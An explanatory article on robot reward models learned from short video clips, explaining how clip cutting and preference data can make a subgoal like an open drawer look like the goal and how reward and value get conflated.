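# Reward learners that treat intermediate subgoal completion as the objective itself

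## Rewards learned from video, and what a subgoal is

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward it receives later. In robotics, the reward has mostly come from a formula that an engineer wrote for one task. For about a decade, researchers have also been learning rewards from video. They train a neural network, called the reward model, on recordings of people or robots doing things, then use it to score the robot's own attempts. Many of these recordings are clips of a few seconds that end when one action is over. The last frame often shows a result, such as an open drawer, that people want only as a step towards something else.

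Suppose a camera records a person making tea. She opens a kitchen drawer, takes out a spoon, closes the drawer and stirs the cup. An annotator cuts the recording into four clips, labeled "open the drawer", "take a spoon", "close the drawer" and "stir the cup". A laboratory collects many such recordings, fits a reward model on the clips and trains a robot arm on the model's scores, hoping the arm will learn to stir tea.

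### The terms, by way of the spoon

The *policy* is the rule, here a trained network, that picks the arm's next movement from what the camera shows. The *reward* is the number the arm receives at each step. Suppose the laboratory pays 1 when the arm has stirred the cup and 0 at every other moment. Training then looks for the policy with the largest total, and that total usually gives less weight to rewards that come later:

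G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward for the next step, R₂ is the reward for the step after that, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, each additional step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%.

The *value* of a state is the total G that the robot can expect from there on, given the policy it follows. Reward concerns the present moment and value the future. If the arm copies the person's four actions, one action per step, and never fails, the numbers come out like this:

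| State | Reward on reaching it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer shut, spoon inside | start | 0.73 |
| Drawer open | 0 | 0.81 |
| Spoon in the gripper, drawer open | 0 | 0.90 |
| Spoon in the gripper, drawer shut | 0 | 1.00 |
| Cup stirred | 1 | 0 (nothing more to come) |

The open drawer earns no reward, but it has a value of 0.81 because the arm stirs the cup on the third action from there. Value also depends on the policy. If the arm leaves the drawer open, it gets to the tea one step sooner, and the value of the starting state rises from 0.73 to 0.81.

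A *final goal* is what the person wants for its own sake, here the stirred cup. A *subgoal* is a state she wants only because it helps her reach the final goal, such as the open drawer or the spoon in her hand. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) calls these terminal and instrumental goals, as do many other papers. The closed drawer is harder to classify because shutting it doesn't help make the tea. We can't tell from the video whether she likes a tidy kitchen, which would make the shut drawer a small final goal of its own, or only wants to avoid bumping her hip on the corner.

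### From recording to robot

Developers start from video because robots produce so little data. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which robots need more data to improve but are too clumsy to collect much that is useful. The largest open robot dataset it lists contained about 2 million recorded runs, or about 5,600 hours at the paper's assumed ten seconds per run. The largest internet video dataset in the survey, InternVid, contained 760,000 hours of video in 230 million clips, which average about twelve seconds each. Clips in a smaller dataset, in which people film themselves performing named actions, average four seconds.

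The videos then need progress labels. People can assign progress scores by hand, or mark only the boundaries between steps and let software fill in the numbers between them. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the easiest method, which labels each frame of a successful demonstration by how much of the recording has elapsed, so frame 60 of a 240-frame recording gets a progress label of 0.25. This takes almost no work, but it assumes that the task advances steadily with time, which is wrong when, for example, the person stops to look for a spoon. Successful recordings also contain no failures, so developers create some by truncating videos, playing them backwards or pairing them with the wrong instruction.

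The laboratory fits the reward model to these labels. The model takes in an image or a stretch of video together with a description of the task, and it returns a judgment, often a single number. The meaning of that number varies a good deal between models. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by what each model's output represents. In the tea example, one model estimates whether the arm has stirred the cup, another how far along the job is, and a third which of two attempts went better. A fourth kind estimates what the current policy can be expected to achieve from this point on, which is value in the sense of the table, or measures the execution by the stage it has reached. Some models combine several of these outputs. Papers call all of them rewards, and a score of 0.8 for an open drawer can be sensible under one reading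 and badly wrong under another.

How much of the video the model receives also matters. An image of a shut drawer could come from the start of the task or from after the spoon has been taken out. If the spoon is outside the frame, a model that scores single images can't tell which. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat progress as something that depends on history and may not be visible in a single frame.

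Policy training comes next. The reward model scores each step of the arm's attempts, which can be new or taken from a stock of old ones. In some set-ups, this score is the robot's only reward. In others, developers add it to a success signal or use the change in score from one step to the next as the reward. The training algorithm then shifts the policy towards whatever earned more. Liang and colleagues point out that an evaluator that picks the best of five finished attempts only needs to rank them correctly. A reward used for training is harder to get right, because the policy keeps changing in whatever way raises the score, including towards behaviour that no recording covered.

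The arm's policy needs no reward to act once deployed in a kitchen, so if it learned in training to wait at the drawer, it will still wait there. Some developers also run an evaluator alongside the policy to raise an alarm or choose between candidate movements.

### Why developers want such rewards

The older way to specify a reward is to write it by hand, which is laborious. For each task, an engineer defines a distance to some target and a condition for success, such as a bowl resting on a plate with the gripper open. That was tolerable when a robot had one task, but a policy that attempts hundreds of tasks needs hundreds of these formulas, and each can go wrong in its own way. The formulas also need measurements. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, complained that engineers often had to install extra sensors just to find out whether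 the robot had done the task. It is easy to put a switch on a drawer, but harder to build a sensor that detects whether tea has been stirred.

One could skip the formula and reward only success at the end. This measures the actual goal, but learning from it is slow in a long task. An untrained arm will almost never open a drawer, find a spoon and stir a cup by accident, so it collects a long run of zeros. An attempt that gets the spoon out and drops it on the floor earns the same zero as one that never touches the drawer. Zhang and colleagues write that the main reason for the recent interest in progress rewards is that a signal at the end cannot show whether a given movement helped, made no difference or undid earlier work.

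An early method from Sermanet and colleagues deliberately built subgoals into the reward. It divided each demonstration video into segments so that the frames within a segment were as similar as possible. The researchers chose the number of steps, but the method found the boundaries without labels. It then trained a classifier for each step, using features from a network already trained to recognise everyday images, and combined the classifiers into one reward that rises as the task moves through the steps. The classifiers needed only 11 to 19 videos of 30 to 50 frames each. A real robot learned to open a door using a reward learned from video of a human hand opening it.

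Later work looked for rewards that would transfer between tasks. Methods such as VIP learned an image representation from video and used the distance to a goal image in that representation as the reward. Systems such as RoboCLIP and VLM-RM used large pretrained networks that match images or video with text, and rewarded the robot according to how well its behaviour matched a description or a demonstration. The obvious next step was to ask a model directly whether the robot had finished the task, but in 2024 McCarthy and colleagues found that weak video-to-text models still limited this approach.

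Reward models from 2025 and 2026, such as ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, RoboReward and Robometer, learn from robot data covering many tasks. The training material for this generation includes failed and half-finished attempts. Several of the models build on large vision-language models, which process images and text together. RoboReward grades a finished attempt from 1 to 5, Robo-Dopamine compares the scene before and after a movement, and Robometer gives progress, success and preference judgments from one network. Their quality is hard to judge. A common test checks whether later frames of a successful demonstration get higher scores, but as Liang and colleagues observe, any score that simply rises with time will pass it.

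### An old warning, and two errors

Reinforcement learning's standard textbook warned about rewarding subgoals long before any of these models existed. It says to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board may find ways to do those things while losing the game. The reward should express what one wants done, and advice about how to do it belongs elsewhere, for instance in the program's initial estimate of value, which experience can correct. For tasks in which success is rare, the textbook acknowledges that bonuses for important subgoals are tempting, but cautions that a learner that collects them may never reach the real goal.

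This is not an absolute rule in the textbook, which also describes experiments in which a learner with limited time or computing power came closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a somewhat different one. Marklund and colleagues set out a natural defence of rewarding subgoals before arguing against it. A robot rewarded in each state a person values may simply learn to do the job the way a person does. This sometimes happens, but they object that the result is very bad in certain environments, where the rewarding state is hard to revisit and a merely useful one is easy to stay in. For example, a cup of tea only needs stirring once, but a robot can leave a drawer open all day.

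With learned rewards, the warning covers two different errors.

One error is a misplaced peak, where the score is highest at the wrong state. A model fitted on "open the drawer" clips, which all end at an open drawer, may give that frame the maximum score. This is correct if the goal is an open drawer. But if the goal is to make tea, and opening the drawer is only the first of four actions, the score peaks after that action and falls when the person shuts the drawer, so correct progress looks like a setback. However the score is used, it does not correctly measure progress on the whole task.

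The other is value paid as reward. Here the number is fine. The model puts the open drawer at 0.81 because tea usually follows, and the table above agrees. The mistake comes afterwards, when the laboratory pays the arm 0.81 for each step it spends in that state, as if an open drawer were the point of the exercise. An arm that stops there goes on collecting for as long as the attempt lasts. Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward and value, and they give it an exact form. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it is a mixture of the true reward r and the value V* under the best policy:

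c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

Here c is any positive number, k is any constant, and β, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the robot receives pure value. (They measure value against the long-run average reward instead of discounting future rewards, which changes the arithmetic but not the idea.) They acknowledge that learned rewards in real settings will rarely fit the equation exactly. A misplaced peak may not fit it even roughly, since a score that is high only because a clip ended there may be unrelated to how much reward lies ahead.

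A robot may linger at an open drawer because of either error or both, and its behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which. One check is to run the reward model over the whole recording, from the shut drawer to the stirred cup. If the score is highest at the open drawer, the peak is in the wrong place. If the score rises as it should until the tea is stirred, the next thing to check is the rule that turns the score into reward.

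## How cutting video into clips makes the end of the clip the goal

The learned reward can peak in the wrong place even when annotators work carefully and the network fits its labels well. Annotators cut a long recording where one action ends and the next begins, and the training objective treats the last frame of any video it receives as the person's goal. That assumption is reasonable for a recording of the whole task, which ends with the tea stirred, but it makes the open drawer the goal when the clip shows only someone opening a drawer.

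### Where the clips come from

Many of the clips come from three collections of human activity video: EPIC-KITCHENS, Ego4D and Something-Something. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes all three as large and easy to obtain, and uses EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person video from home kitchens, for its own reward model. The version it uses has 90,000 segments, 20 million frames and 20,000 different text annotations. The average segment is therefore about 220 frames long, or roughly four seconds at 50 to 60 frames per second. Each annotation covers four or five segments on average, though a phrase like "open drawer" presumably appears far more often, and many longer descriptions only once.

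Ego4D holds about 3,000 hours of first-person video from around the world, and researchers have cut it into clips of different lengths. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) used about 72,000 clips of 10 to 150 frames, averaging 60, for VIP, which scores a frame by its distance from a goal image. In *Rank2Reward*, Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024) used 27,000 segments of people handling objects, with an average length of eight seconds.

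Something-Something is a collection of four-second clips in which people film themselves performing a named action. The name comes from its captions, which leave the object blank, as in "opening something". Unlike the actions in the other two sets, these weren't steps toward a larger goal. Someone who opens a drawer in EPIC-KITCHENS goes on to do something else, which the rest of the recording shows, whereas someone in Something-Something opened the drawer only to film the action in the caption.

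### What each objective takes as the goal

VIP starts from an invented reward. Suppose the person in the video wants to reach a goal frame g. Every other frame costs her 1, and g itself costs nothing:

r(o, g) = 0 if frame o is g, and −1 otherwise

The value of a frame is then a discounted count of the frames still to go. If K frames remain on the shortest route, the value is

V = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴷ⁻¹) = −(1 − γᴷ) / (1 − γ)

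VIP sets γ to 0.98, which gives −9.1 with 10 frames to go, −31.8 with 50 and −47.6 with 150.

VIP trains an encoder that turns each frame into a list of 1,024 numbers. It defines this value as minus the distance d between the frame's list and the goal frame's list, so it needs no separate value network. For each stretch of video, the loss uses the start frame, the goal frame, and two consecutive frames between them.

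loss = (1 − γ)·d(start, goal) + log of the average of exp(1 + γ·d(next, goal) − d(now, goal))

The first part of the loss pulls the start and the goal together. The second part grows unless the current frame is about one step further from the goal than the next frame, so it spaces out the frames in between. The loss doesn't require data on the person's hand movements or a label for the action.

Ma and colleagues reason that any stretch of a video is also a valid video, so each VIP training step draws a random stretch from a clip and uses the last frame of that stretch as the goal. In the drawer clip, this frame may show the open drawer, but it may also show a half-open drawer or a hand on the handle. VIP therefore doesn't treat the end of the clip as special. It learns how far apart two frames are, and the user later supplies the goal image, so the score peaks at an open drawer if that image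 shows one. In the real-robot tests, the researchers set the goal by averaging the encodings of the last frames of all the demonstrations for a task.

The cuts still limit what VIP can learn. No stretch starts at the drawer and ends at the stirred cup, because those frames lie in different clips. Each loss also includes some frames from other clips and pushes them away from the goal frame.

Even uncut recordings wouldn't help much at this discount. Suppose a 30-second tea recording runs at ten frames per second and the drawer is open at second 6. If the goal is the stirred cup, the ideal value is −49.9 at the start and −49.6 at the open drawer, so opening the drawer raises the value by only 0.3. The same movement raises it by 35 if the goal is the open drawer. A developer who wants a strong signal for the first six seconds therefore has an obvious reason to use the picture of the open drawer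 as the goal.

LIV extends VIP to text, and it does fix the goal at the end of the clip. Each training video has a text annotation, which Ma and colleagues assume describes the outcome visible in the last frame. LIV also trains on shorter stretches of each clip, but they all end at the clip's last frame.

A second loss ties that frame to its annotation:

loss = −log( exp s(g, l) / average of exp s(g′, l) )

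Here s measures the similarity between the encodings of a frame and a text, l is the annotation, g is the last frame of its clip, and g′ runs over the last frames of the clips in the batch. The loss falls as the encoding of "open the drawer" moves closer to that of the open drawer, relative to the last frames of the other clips. During pre-training, the researchers also added a version of the VIP loss with the annotation in place of the goal image, which spaces out earlier frames according to their distance from the text as well.

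The LIV paper proves that its text version of VIP, when applied to videos made of one repeated frame, becomes the ordinary matching loss of CLIP, a widely used model that pairs images with captions. The proof suggests that LIV treats a clip's annotation roughly as a caption for its final frame.

For "open the drawer", the end of the clip is the right goal. The trained LIV model's score could also distinguish between opening and closing a fridge in uncut robot videos that contain both, although the researchers report failures too. In another video, a robot put a hat on a bottle but lifted it higher than necessary, and its distance from the goal rose for a while. Ma and colleagues correctly read this as a sign of inefficient movement, but a necessary detour could produce the same rise.

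PROGRESSOR, by Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, uses time as its label, but not simply the elapsed share of a recording, t/T. The model receives three frames: a start frame i, a current frame j and a goal frame g. The label is the position of the current frame between the other two:

progress = |j − i| / |g − i|

If i is the first frame of the video and g the last, this is t/T. Training draws all three frames at random, so i and g are usually other frames. In EPIC-KITCHENS, the start and the goal could be up to 2,000 frames apart, enough for nine average-length segments. A goal frame can fall at the end of an action or anywhere inside one.

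The model predicts progress as a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, because camera movement and repeated motions make exact progress hard to read from a video. When the current frame was replaced with one from a different video, the label was −1. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes steady progress.

Yang and colleagues dispense with numerical labels. Rank2Reward takes two frames from one successful video and learns to tell which came later. It gives each frame a score u and sets the probability that frame a came after frame b to

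P(a after b) = exp u(a) / (exp u(a) + exp u(b))

Training raises this probability for pairs in the right order. An open drawer scores higher than a shut one because it comes later in the clip, and no frame has to score exactly 1. A clip and a full recording therefore give the same order for any two frames that appear in both. Because both frames of a pair come from the same video, training on clips never compares the drawer with the tea. Their relative scores depend on how the network generalises.

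Ranking also requires information about the task. If half the clips show drawers opening and half show drawers closing, and nothing in the model's input identifies the task, the ranking pairs cancel out and the model does best by scoring open and closed drawers equally. Yang and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by training a separate model for each task. On Ego4D, they trained one model for all tasks and gave it the last frame of each clip as the goal. They also added a classifier that predicts whether a frame and a goal come from the same clip, and combined its output with the ranking.

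This classifier might score a necessary step too low, which is the opposite of a misplaced peak. An eight-second clip will seldom show both an open drawer and a stirred cup, so a frame of the drawer could score low when the goal is tea, even though the drawer had to be opened. The researchers' check on Ego4D couldn't show this. They plotted four held-out segments, and the score rose towards each segment's own last frame. When they substituted the wrong goal, the score stayed lower and didn't rise steadily.

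The Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD), which Chen, Nair and Finn introduced in 2021, does not take order into account. It takes two videos and estimates whether they show the same task. The user supplies a video of a person opening a drawer, and the robot's attempt earns a high score if it looks like the same task. The example sets the goal, and "the same task" means the same action category in the training data. Yang and colleagues object that such video classifiers can specify a robot's task but don't guide it through the steps. A classifier trained on categories that cover only single actions can't learn from them that opening a drawer is part of making tea.

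Despite these differences, the papers tested their models on tasks about as long as the clips. LIV included "open drawer" among its six instructions in one simulated environment. PROGRESSOR and Rank2Reward trained real robot arms to open a drawer, and VIP trained one to close a drawer. In each case, opening or closing the drawer was the final goal, so these tests couldn't reveal whether the reward would peak at a subgoal in a longer task.

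### The drawer at second 6

Suppose that 30-second recording has four clips: opening the drawer until second 6, taking the spoon until second 12, closing the drawer until second 16, and stirring until second 30. With t/T as the label, the frames at the boundaries come out as follows:

| Frame | As the end of its clip | As the start of the next clip | In the whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open, second 6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
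| Spoon out, second 12 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Drawer shut again, second 16 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Cup stirred, second 30 | 1.0 | no next clip | 1.00 |

None of these numbers is a labelling mistake. They answer different questions about one picture.

A model that receives only the picture, trains equally often on the 6-second clip and the whole recording, and minimises squared error will predict the average of their labels, 1.0 and 0.2, which is 0.6. That is too low for opening a drawer and too high for making tea. Adding the clip of taking the spoon, labelled 0, lowers the average to 0.4, which is wrong for all three. A model that outputs a bell curve, as PROGRESSOR does, could at least reflect the conflict in its spread. Without a goal frame, it would fit the labels 1.0 and 0.2 with a mean of 0.6 and a spread of at least 0.4, but it would have no way to resolve the conflict. More video of the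 same kind wouldn't help either model.

PROGRESSOR also receives an image of the goal, which shows the open drawer for the clip and the stirred cup for the full recording. The values 1.0 and 0.2 therefore belong to different inputs, and the model can learn both. Text can also distinguish the two if the clip is labeled "open the drawer" and the recording "make a cup of tea". Progress should depend on the task in this way, and Zhang and colleagues make the general point that one observation can represent different amounts of progress under different tasks. With correct text and both kinds of video, a model can learn that an open drawer completes the short task and is an early step in the longer one.

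The task text has less influence on the score when the training set lacks whole recordings. Suppose the set contains thousands of "open drawer" clips and no example of making tea. Given the task of making tea and an image of an open drawer, the model will still return a score, but no training label has constrained it. The score may be sensible if the underlying language model has learned enough about tea, but it may also be close to 1 because the image looks like the end of so many clips.

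Text instructions can reinforce the error. If a laboratory cuts the recording into four clips and labels each one "make a cup of tea", the t/T rule assigns 1.0 to the open drawer at the end of one clip. The model then learns that an open drawer means the tea is made, and reading the instruction more carefully doesn't correct this.

Long instructions are also difficult because they often contain short ones. In one of LIV's simulated environments, a program wrote each description by stringing together everything a random run had achieved, such as "close drawer turn faucet right push black mug right". Policies that Ma and colleagues trained there with CLIP's encoding of the text succeeded in 19.4% of attempts, compared with 28.6% when each description was replaced by a plain code number. The researchers suspect that CLIP's encoding doesn't distinguish combined instructions from their parts.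 LIV's own text encoding did better than the code numbers, at 30.6% against 26.1%. The experiment tested policies, but a reward model that confuses "open the drawer" with "open the drawer, take a spoon and stir the tea" would also put the peak reward in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues warn that language leaves more of the physical detail unspecified as tasks get longer and have more parts.

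Even full recordings with clear text leave some problems. The label 0.2 is based on elapsed time, so if the person had taken a minute to make the tea, the same open drawer would have been labeled 0.1. And because the recordings all show successes, none shows a drawer that someone opened and then left open while nothing else happened. A model that scores single pictures will presumably keep returning about 0.2 in that case, which is correct. But a model that receives the whole video so far can also fit its labels by estimating how long the video has been running. After 30 seconds in front of an open drawer, it might give the score for a finished cup of tea.

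### What newer training material adds

Liang and colleagues examine the training data of the newer reward models and ask what distinction each kind of example teaches. Their answers are directly relevant to the drawer case.

RoboReward uses shortened episodes. For the tea, this would mean stopping the recording at second 6, keeping the instruction "make a cup of tea" and lowering the grade to partial credit. Of the methods here, this counters the misplaced peak most directly, because the same picture that received full marks at the end of an "open the drawer" clip now receives only partial credit under the tea instruction. However, shortened episodes show a competent attempt that breaks off, whereas a stalled robot goes on producing video. They don't settle whether a model would treat an open drawer after 30 seconds like one at second 6, and Liang and colleagues caution that a judge of outcomes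 can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover.

RoboReward also keeps some videos whole and changes the instruction. The drawer clip might appear with "stir the cup", and the right grade is then low. This teaches the model to read the instruction, which it must do to grade any video. It teaches less about the difference between a step and a whole task, because the substituted instruction usually has nothing to do with the video. If the new instruction is "make a cup of tea", a failing grade is too harsh, since the person in the video has started the task. Liang and colleagues also note that swapping instructions doesn't produce cases where a robot follows much of the original instruction but puts the right object in the wrong place.

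ReWiND plays parts of successful videos backwards and labels the backward part with falling progress. This teaches the model that a score can go down, which ordinary demonstrations never show. But the method addresses lost progress, and a robot that waits at an open drawer hasn't lost any. For the tea task, backward video may mislead the model, because an opening drawer played in reverse looks like a closing drawer, and closing the drawer is the third step. Only full tea recordings can show the model that closing the drawer counts as progress. Liang and colleagues make the related objection that real setbacks, such as a dropped object, happen forwards in time and needn't look like reversed video.

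ReWiND's handling of frame positions is more relevant to the waiting robot. Networks that process video normally receive a code for each frame's position in the sequence. ReWiND supplies this code only for the first frame, so the model can't simply infer progress from the frame number. World Value Models, another recent method, repeats some stretches of frames, reverses others, and adjusts the progress labels to match. A repeated stretch imitates a robot that has stopped, which should teach the model that progress stays flat while nothing happens.

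Robometer adds comparisons between attempts. Its training collection holds more than a million robot runs from 21 platforms, including failed and clumsy ones. Comparisons teach the model to tell a step from the whole task only if they pair a run that finishes the tea with one that stops at the drawer, both under the same instruction. Even then, the model learns only which run ranks higher, so the run that stops at the open drawer could score 0.2 or 0.95 as long as the finished run scores more. Robometer's separate success output helps because it can stay at 0 even when the progress score is high, provided the training data include runs that got close and stopped.

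ProcVLM first lists the actions that remain, then uses that list to score the progress shown in a frame. If the frame shows an open drawer and the instruction is to make tea, the list should still include getting the spoon, closing the drawer and stirring, so the score should be low. The score therefore depends on the list being right, and Liang and colleagues point out that a wrong list produces a smooth score for the wrong procedure.

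Tests would have to show whether these additions work in practice, but they all require a record of the larger task, which clips of human activity often lack. RoboReward can shorten an episode and label it unfinished because someone recorded what the whole episode was for. A clip labeled "open drawer" doesn't include that information. For EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D, a laboratory could go back to the longer recording and see what the person did next, but a Something-Something clip has no such recording, and no instruction under which the open drawer would be worth 0.2.

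## Why recorded behaviour does not show which goals are wanted for themselves

A clip that ends when a drawer is open doesn't show whether the person wanted the drawer open or wanted the spoon inside. Someone airing a musty drawer and someone about to make tea pull the handle in the same way. A reward model therefore couldn't distinguish these goals from such clips, even if it had an unlimited number of them, processed every frame correctly, and fit the data exactly.

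### One behaviour, many rewards

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner observes someone who acts well and tries to infer the reward she was maximising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. This set always includes a constant reward, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour is most clearly better than the alternatives, but this may not be the reward the person was maximising.

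Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom is left. They assume a slightly random person, who takes better actions more often but occasionally takes any of them. The learner knows the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s, and it knows where each action leads. Now pick any function v over the states, however arbitrary. Exactly one reward makes the observed behaviour optimal and has v as its value function:

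f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·(expected v of the next state)

Here λ measures how randomly the person acts. The behaviour doesn't constrain v at all, so a problem with n states leaves n numbers undetermined.

Suppose that λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and that a person facing a shut drawer opens it 90% of the time and leaves it alone 10%. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is −0.1 for opening the drawer and −2.3 for leaving it, so opening is worth 2.2 more in itself. If v is 2.44 for the open drawer and still zero for the shut one, the reward for opening drops to −2.3, the same as for leaving it. In that case, opening the drawer is worth no more to her in itself than leaving it shut, and she opens it only for what she can do next. Both rewards predict that she opens it 90% of the time, so more recordings of the same choice won't show which is right.

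Cao and colleagues observe that many methods in this field implicitly assume the person is short-sighted, which amounts to treating v as constant. Those methods would attribute the whole 2.2 to the act of opening the drawer.

If several rewards lead to the same behaviour, it doesn't matter which one the learner picks for a robot with the person's body in the person's kitchen. It does matter if the robot's gripper can open drawers but can't hold a spoon. A reward for having the spoon would then give the robot no reason to touch the drawer, while a reward for opening the drawer would still lead the robot to open it. Cao and colleagues want the actual reward so that they can predict what someone would do in changed circumstances.

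A learner can infer even less from clips than the theorem implies, because the theorem assumes the learner knows what the person does in every state. Cao and colleagues also show that a learner gets no information about the reward in states that the demonstrations can't reach. An "open drawer" clip doesn't show the person reaching the cup or anything else they do once the drawer is open.

### What people weigh when they compare clips

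Another approach is to show people pairs of short robot clips, ask which clip in each pair is better, and train the reward model on their choices. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that learning from such choices may require weaker assumptions than inverse reinforcement learning, because people can judge whether the outcomes they see meet their goals.

The learner still has to assume something about how she chooses. The standard method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that she adds up the reward received in each clip. Marklund and Van Roy propose that she also considers what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Their score, the *bootstrapped return*, adds the value of the last state to the rewards received before it. For a clip that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the two scores are:

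standard score = r(s₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + r(s_T)

bootstrapped return = r(s₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

This is the form that the standard score takes when Marklund and colleagues use it in their proof. V(s_T) includes the last state's own reward and everything the viewer expects afterwards. Under either account, she is more likely to choose the clip with the higher score:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

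The bootstrapped return seems closer to how people choose. Suppose an arm opens the drawer in one clip and leaves it shut in the other, and neither clip shows any tea. A viewer who wants tea and counts only the reward received would have to pick at random, but most people would surely pick the open drawer. Marklund and Van Roy also point to the results of Christiano and colleagues, whose learned rewards reflected future reward.

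If viewers choose by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes the standard score, it learns value in place of reward. Marklund and colleagues prove this for a simple kind of data in their Theorem 2. Each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same starting state, the comparisons link all the states in a chain, and the number of choices is unlimited. Under these conditions, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

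The tea task shows how this happens. Suppose that the open drawer blocks the way to the cup, so the task needs all four actions, and that a stirred cup pays 10. With γ = 0.9 and each state's own reward counted in its value, the numbers are:

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward, with the shut drawer set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer shut, spoon inside | 0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Drawer open | 0 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
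| Spoon in the gripper, drawer open | 0 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| Spoon in the gripper, drawer shut | 0 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| Cup stirred | 10 | 10.0 | 3.4 |

Both clips in one pair start at the shut drawer. The arm opens it in one clip and waits in the other. The values differ by 0.73, so the viewer picks the clip with the open drawer 67% of the time, and the learner has to reproduce that rate. The reward of the shared starting state cancels in the learner's formula, so the learned rewards of the two end states must differ by 0.73. Comparing "take the spoon" with "wait" gives a difference of 0.81, and the same comparison for shutting the drawer and for stirring gives 0.90 and 1.00. These four comparisons connect all five states.

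The reward for the stirred cup should be 10 higher than for the open drawer, but the learned reward is only 2.7 higher. The open drawer should get no more reward than the shut drawer, but its learned lead over the shut drawer is about a fifth of the cup's. This is full conflation (β = 1 in the earlier equation). Marklund and colleagues also give a three-state example in which a robot trained on such a reward never leaves the subgoal.

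Longer clips weaken the effect because value enters the viewer's score only once per clip. Suppose there are two four-step clips. In one, the arm opens the drawer on the first step and then waits, and in the other it leaves the drawer shut. The viewer's scores still differ by 0.73, but the learner spreads this difference over four frames, so an open drawer gains 0.18 per step. With 40-step clips, it would gain 0.018 per step. Rewards received during the clip still count in full. Marklund and colleagues therefore expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value. They don't consider this safe, because even slightly conflating the two ruins the result in their three-state example.

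The mixture also depends on which pairs the viewers see. Marklund and Van Roy describe one action that has reward 0 and leads to a state with value 1, and another that has reward 0.5 and leads to a state with value −1. Viewers choose the clip with the first action about 82% of the time. If enough of the data looks like this, the learner assigns the higher reward to the first action, although its true reward is lower. This can happen even when the viewers' estimates of value are correct.

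The bootstrapped return is also a simplification, because in this model the viewer's expectations depend only on the last state. The viewer expects as much from an open drawer after 40 steps of waiting as after one. A real viewer might start to doubt that the arm would ever fetch the spoon.

### Scoring the action instead of the state

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, also doubt that viewers only add up reward, but they reach a milder conclusion. They assume that viewers judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. The *optimal advantage* measures this:

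A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The optimal advantage of action a in state s is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where Q*(s, a) is the total expected reward from taking a and then acting optimally, and V*(s) is the total from acting optimally from the start. The best action always has an advantage of 0, and any worse action has a negative one. At the shut drawer, opening it has an advantage of 0 and waiting has an advantage of −0.73. At the open drawer, taking the spoon has an advantage of 0 and waiting has an advantage of −0.81. If viewers choose by the sum of these advantages but the learner assumes they use the standard score, it learns an estimate of the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward.

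The gaps between the actions match the differences in the value table. If two clips start in the same state and chance plays no part, the bootstrapped return and the advantage predict the same choices. But the learner assigns its number to a state in Marklund and colleagues' proof, and to an action taken in a state in Knox and colleagues' account. Knox and colleagues' viewers also allow for how good the starting position was. An arm that waits at the open drawer therefore earns 0.73 per step under the learned state reward in the table, but loses 0.81 per step under the advantage.

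The arm learns the right policy when its reward is the exact advantage. In every state, the best action has a reward of 0 and all others have negative rewards, so the highest possible total from any state is 0, and the arm gets it only by always taking a best action. Knox and colleagues prove that the same policies remain optimal for any discount factor. In simulated gridworlds, a standard learning algorithm also needed less experience when trained on the exact or estimated advantage than on the true reward.

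Real data give only an estimate of the advantage, and that estimate can be off by a constant that changes what the arm does. Adding the same number to every action's score doesn't change any predicted choice between equally long clips, so the data don't determine where zero is. Suppose the learned scores are all 2 too high. Waiting at the open drawer then scores 1.19 per step, or 11.9 in total after discounting if the arm waits forever. Finishing the tea from there takes three actions that score 2 each, for a discounted total of 5.4, so the arm does better by never finishing. If the scores are all 2 too low, every action scores below zero, and the arm will end any task as soon as it can, including one that should continue.

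Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated viewers in 90 small gridworlds, for a total of 1,080 runs. They compared using the estimate as a reward with taking the action that has the highest estimated advantage. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which method would do better from whether the most rewarding loop, a path that returns to its starting state, had a reward above or below zero. Taking the action with the highest estimated advantage avoids the problem because shifting every estimate by the same amount doesn't change which one is highest. For developers who use the estimate as a reward, the researchers suggest adding clips that continue after the task is over. In their tests, this moved the best action's estimated advantage closer to zero, but not all the way.

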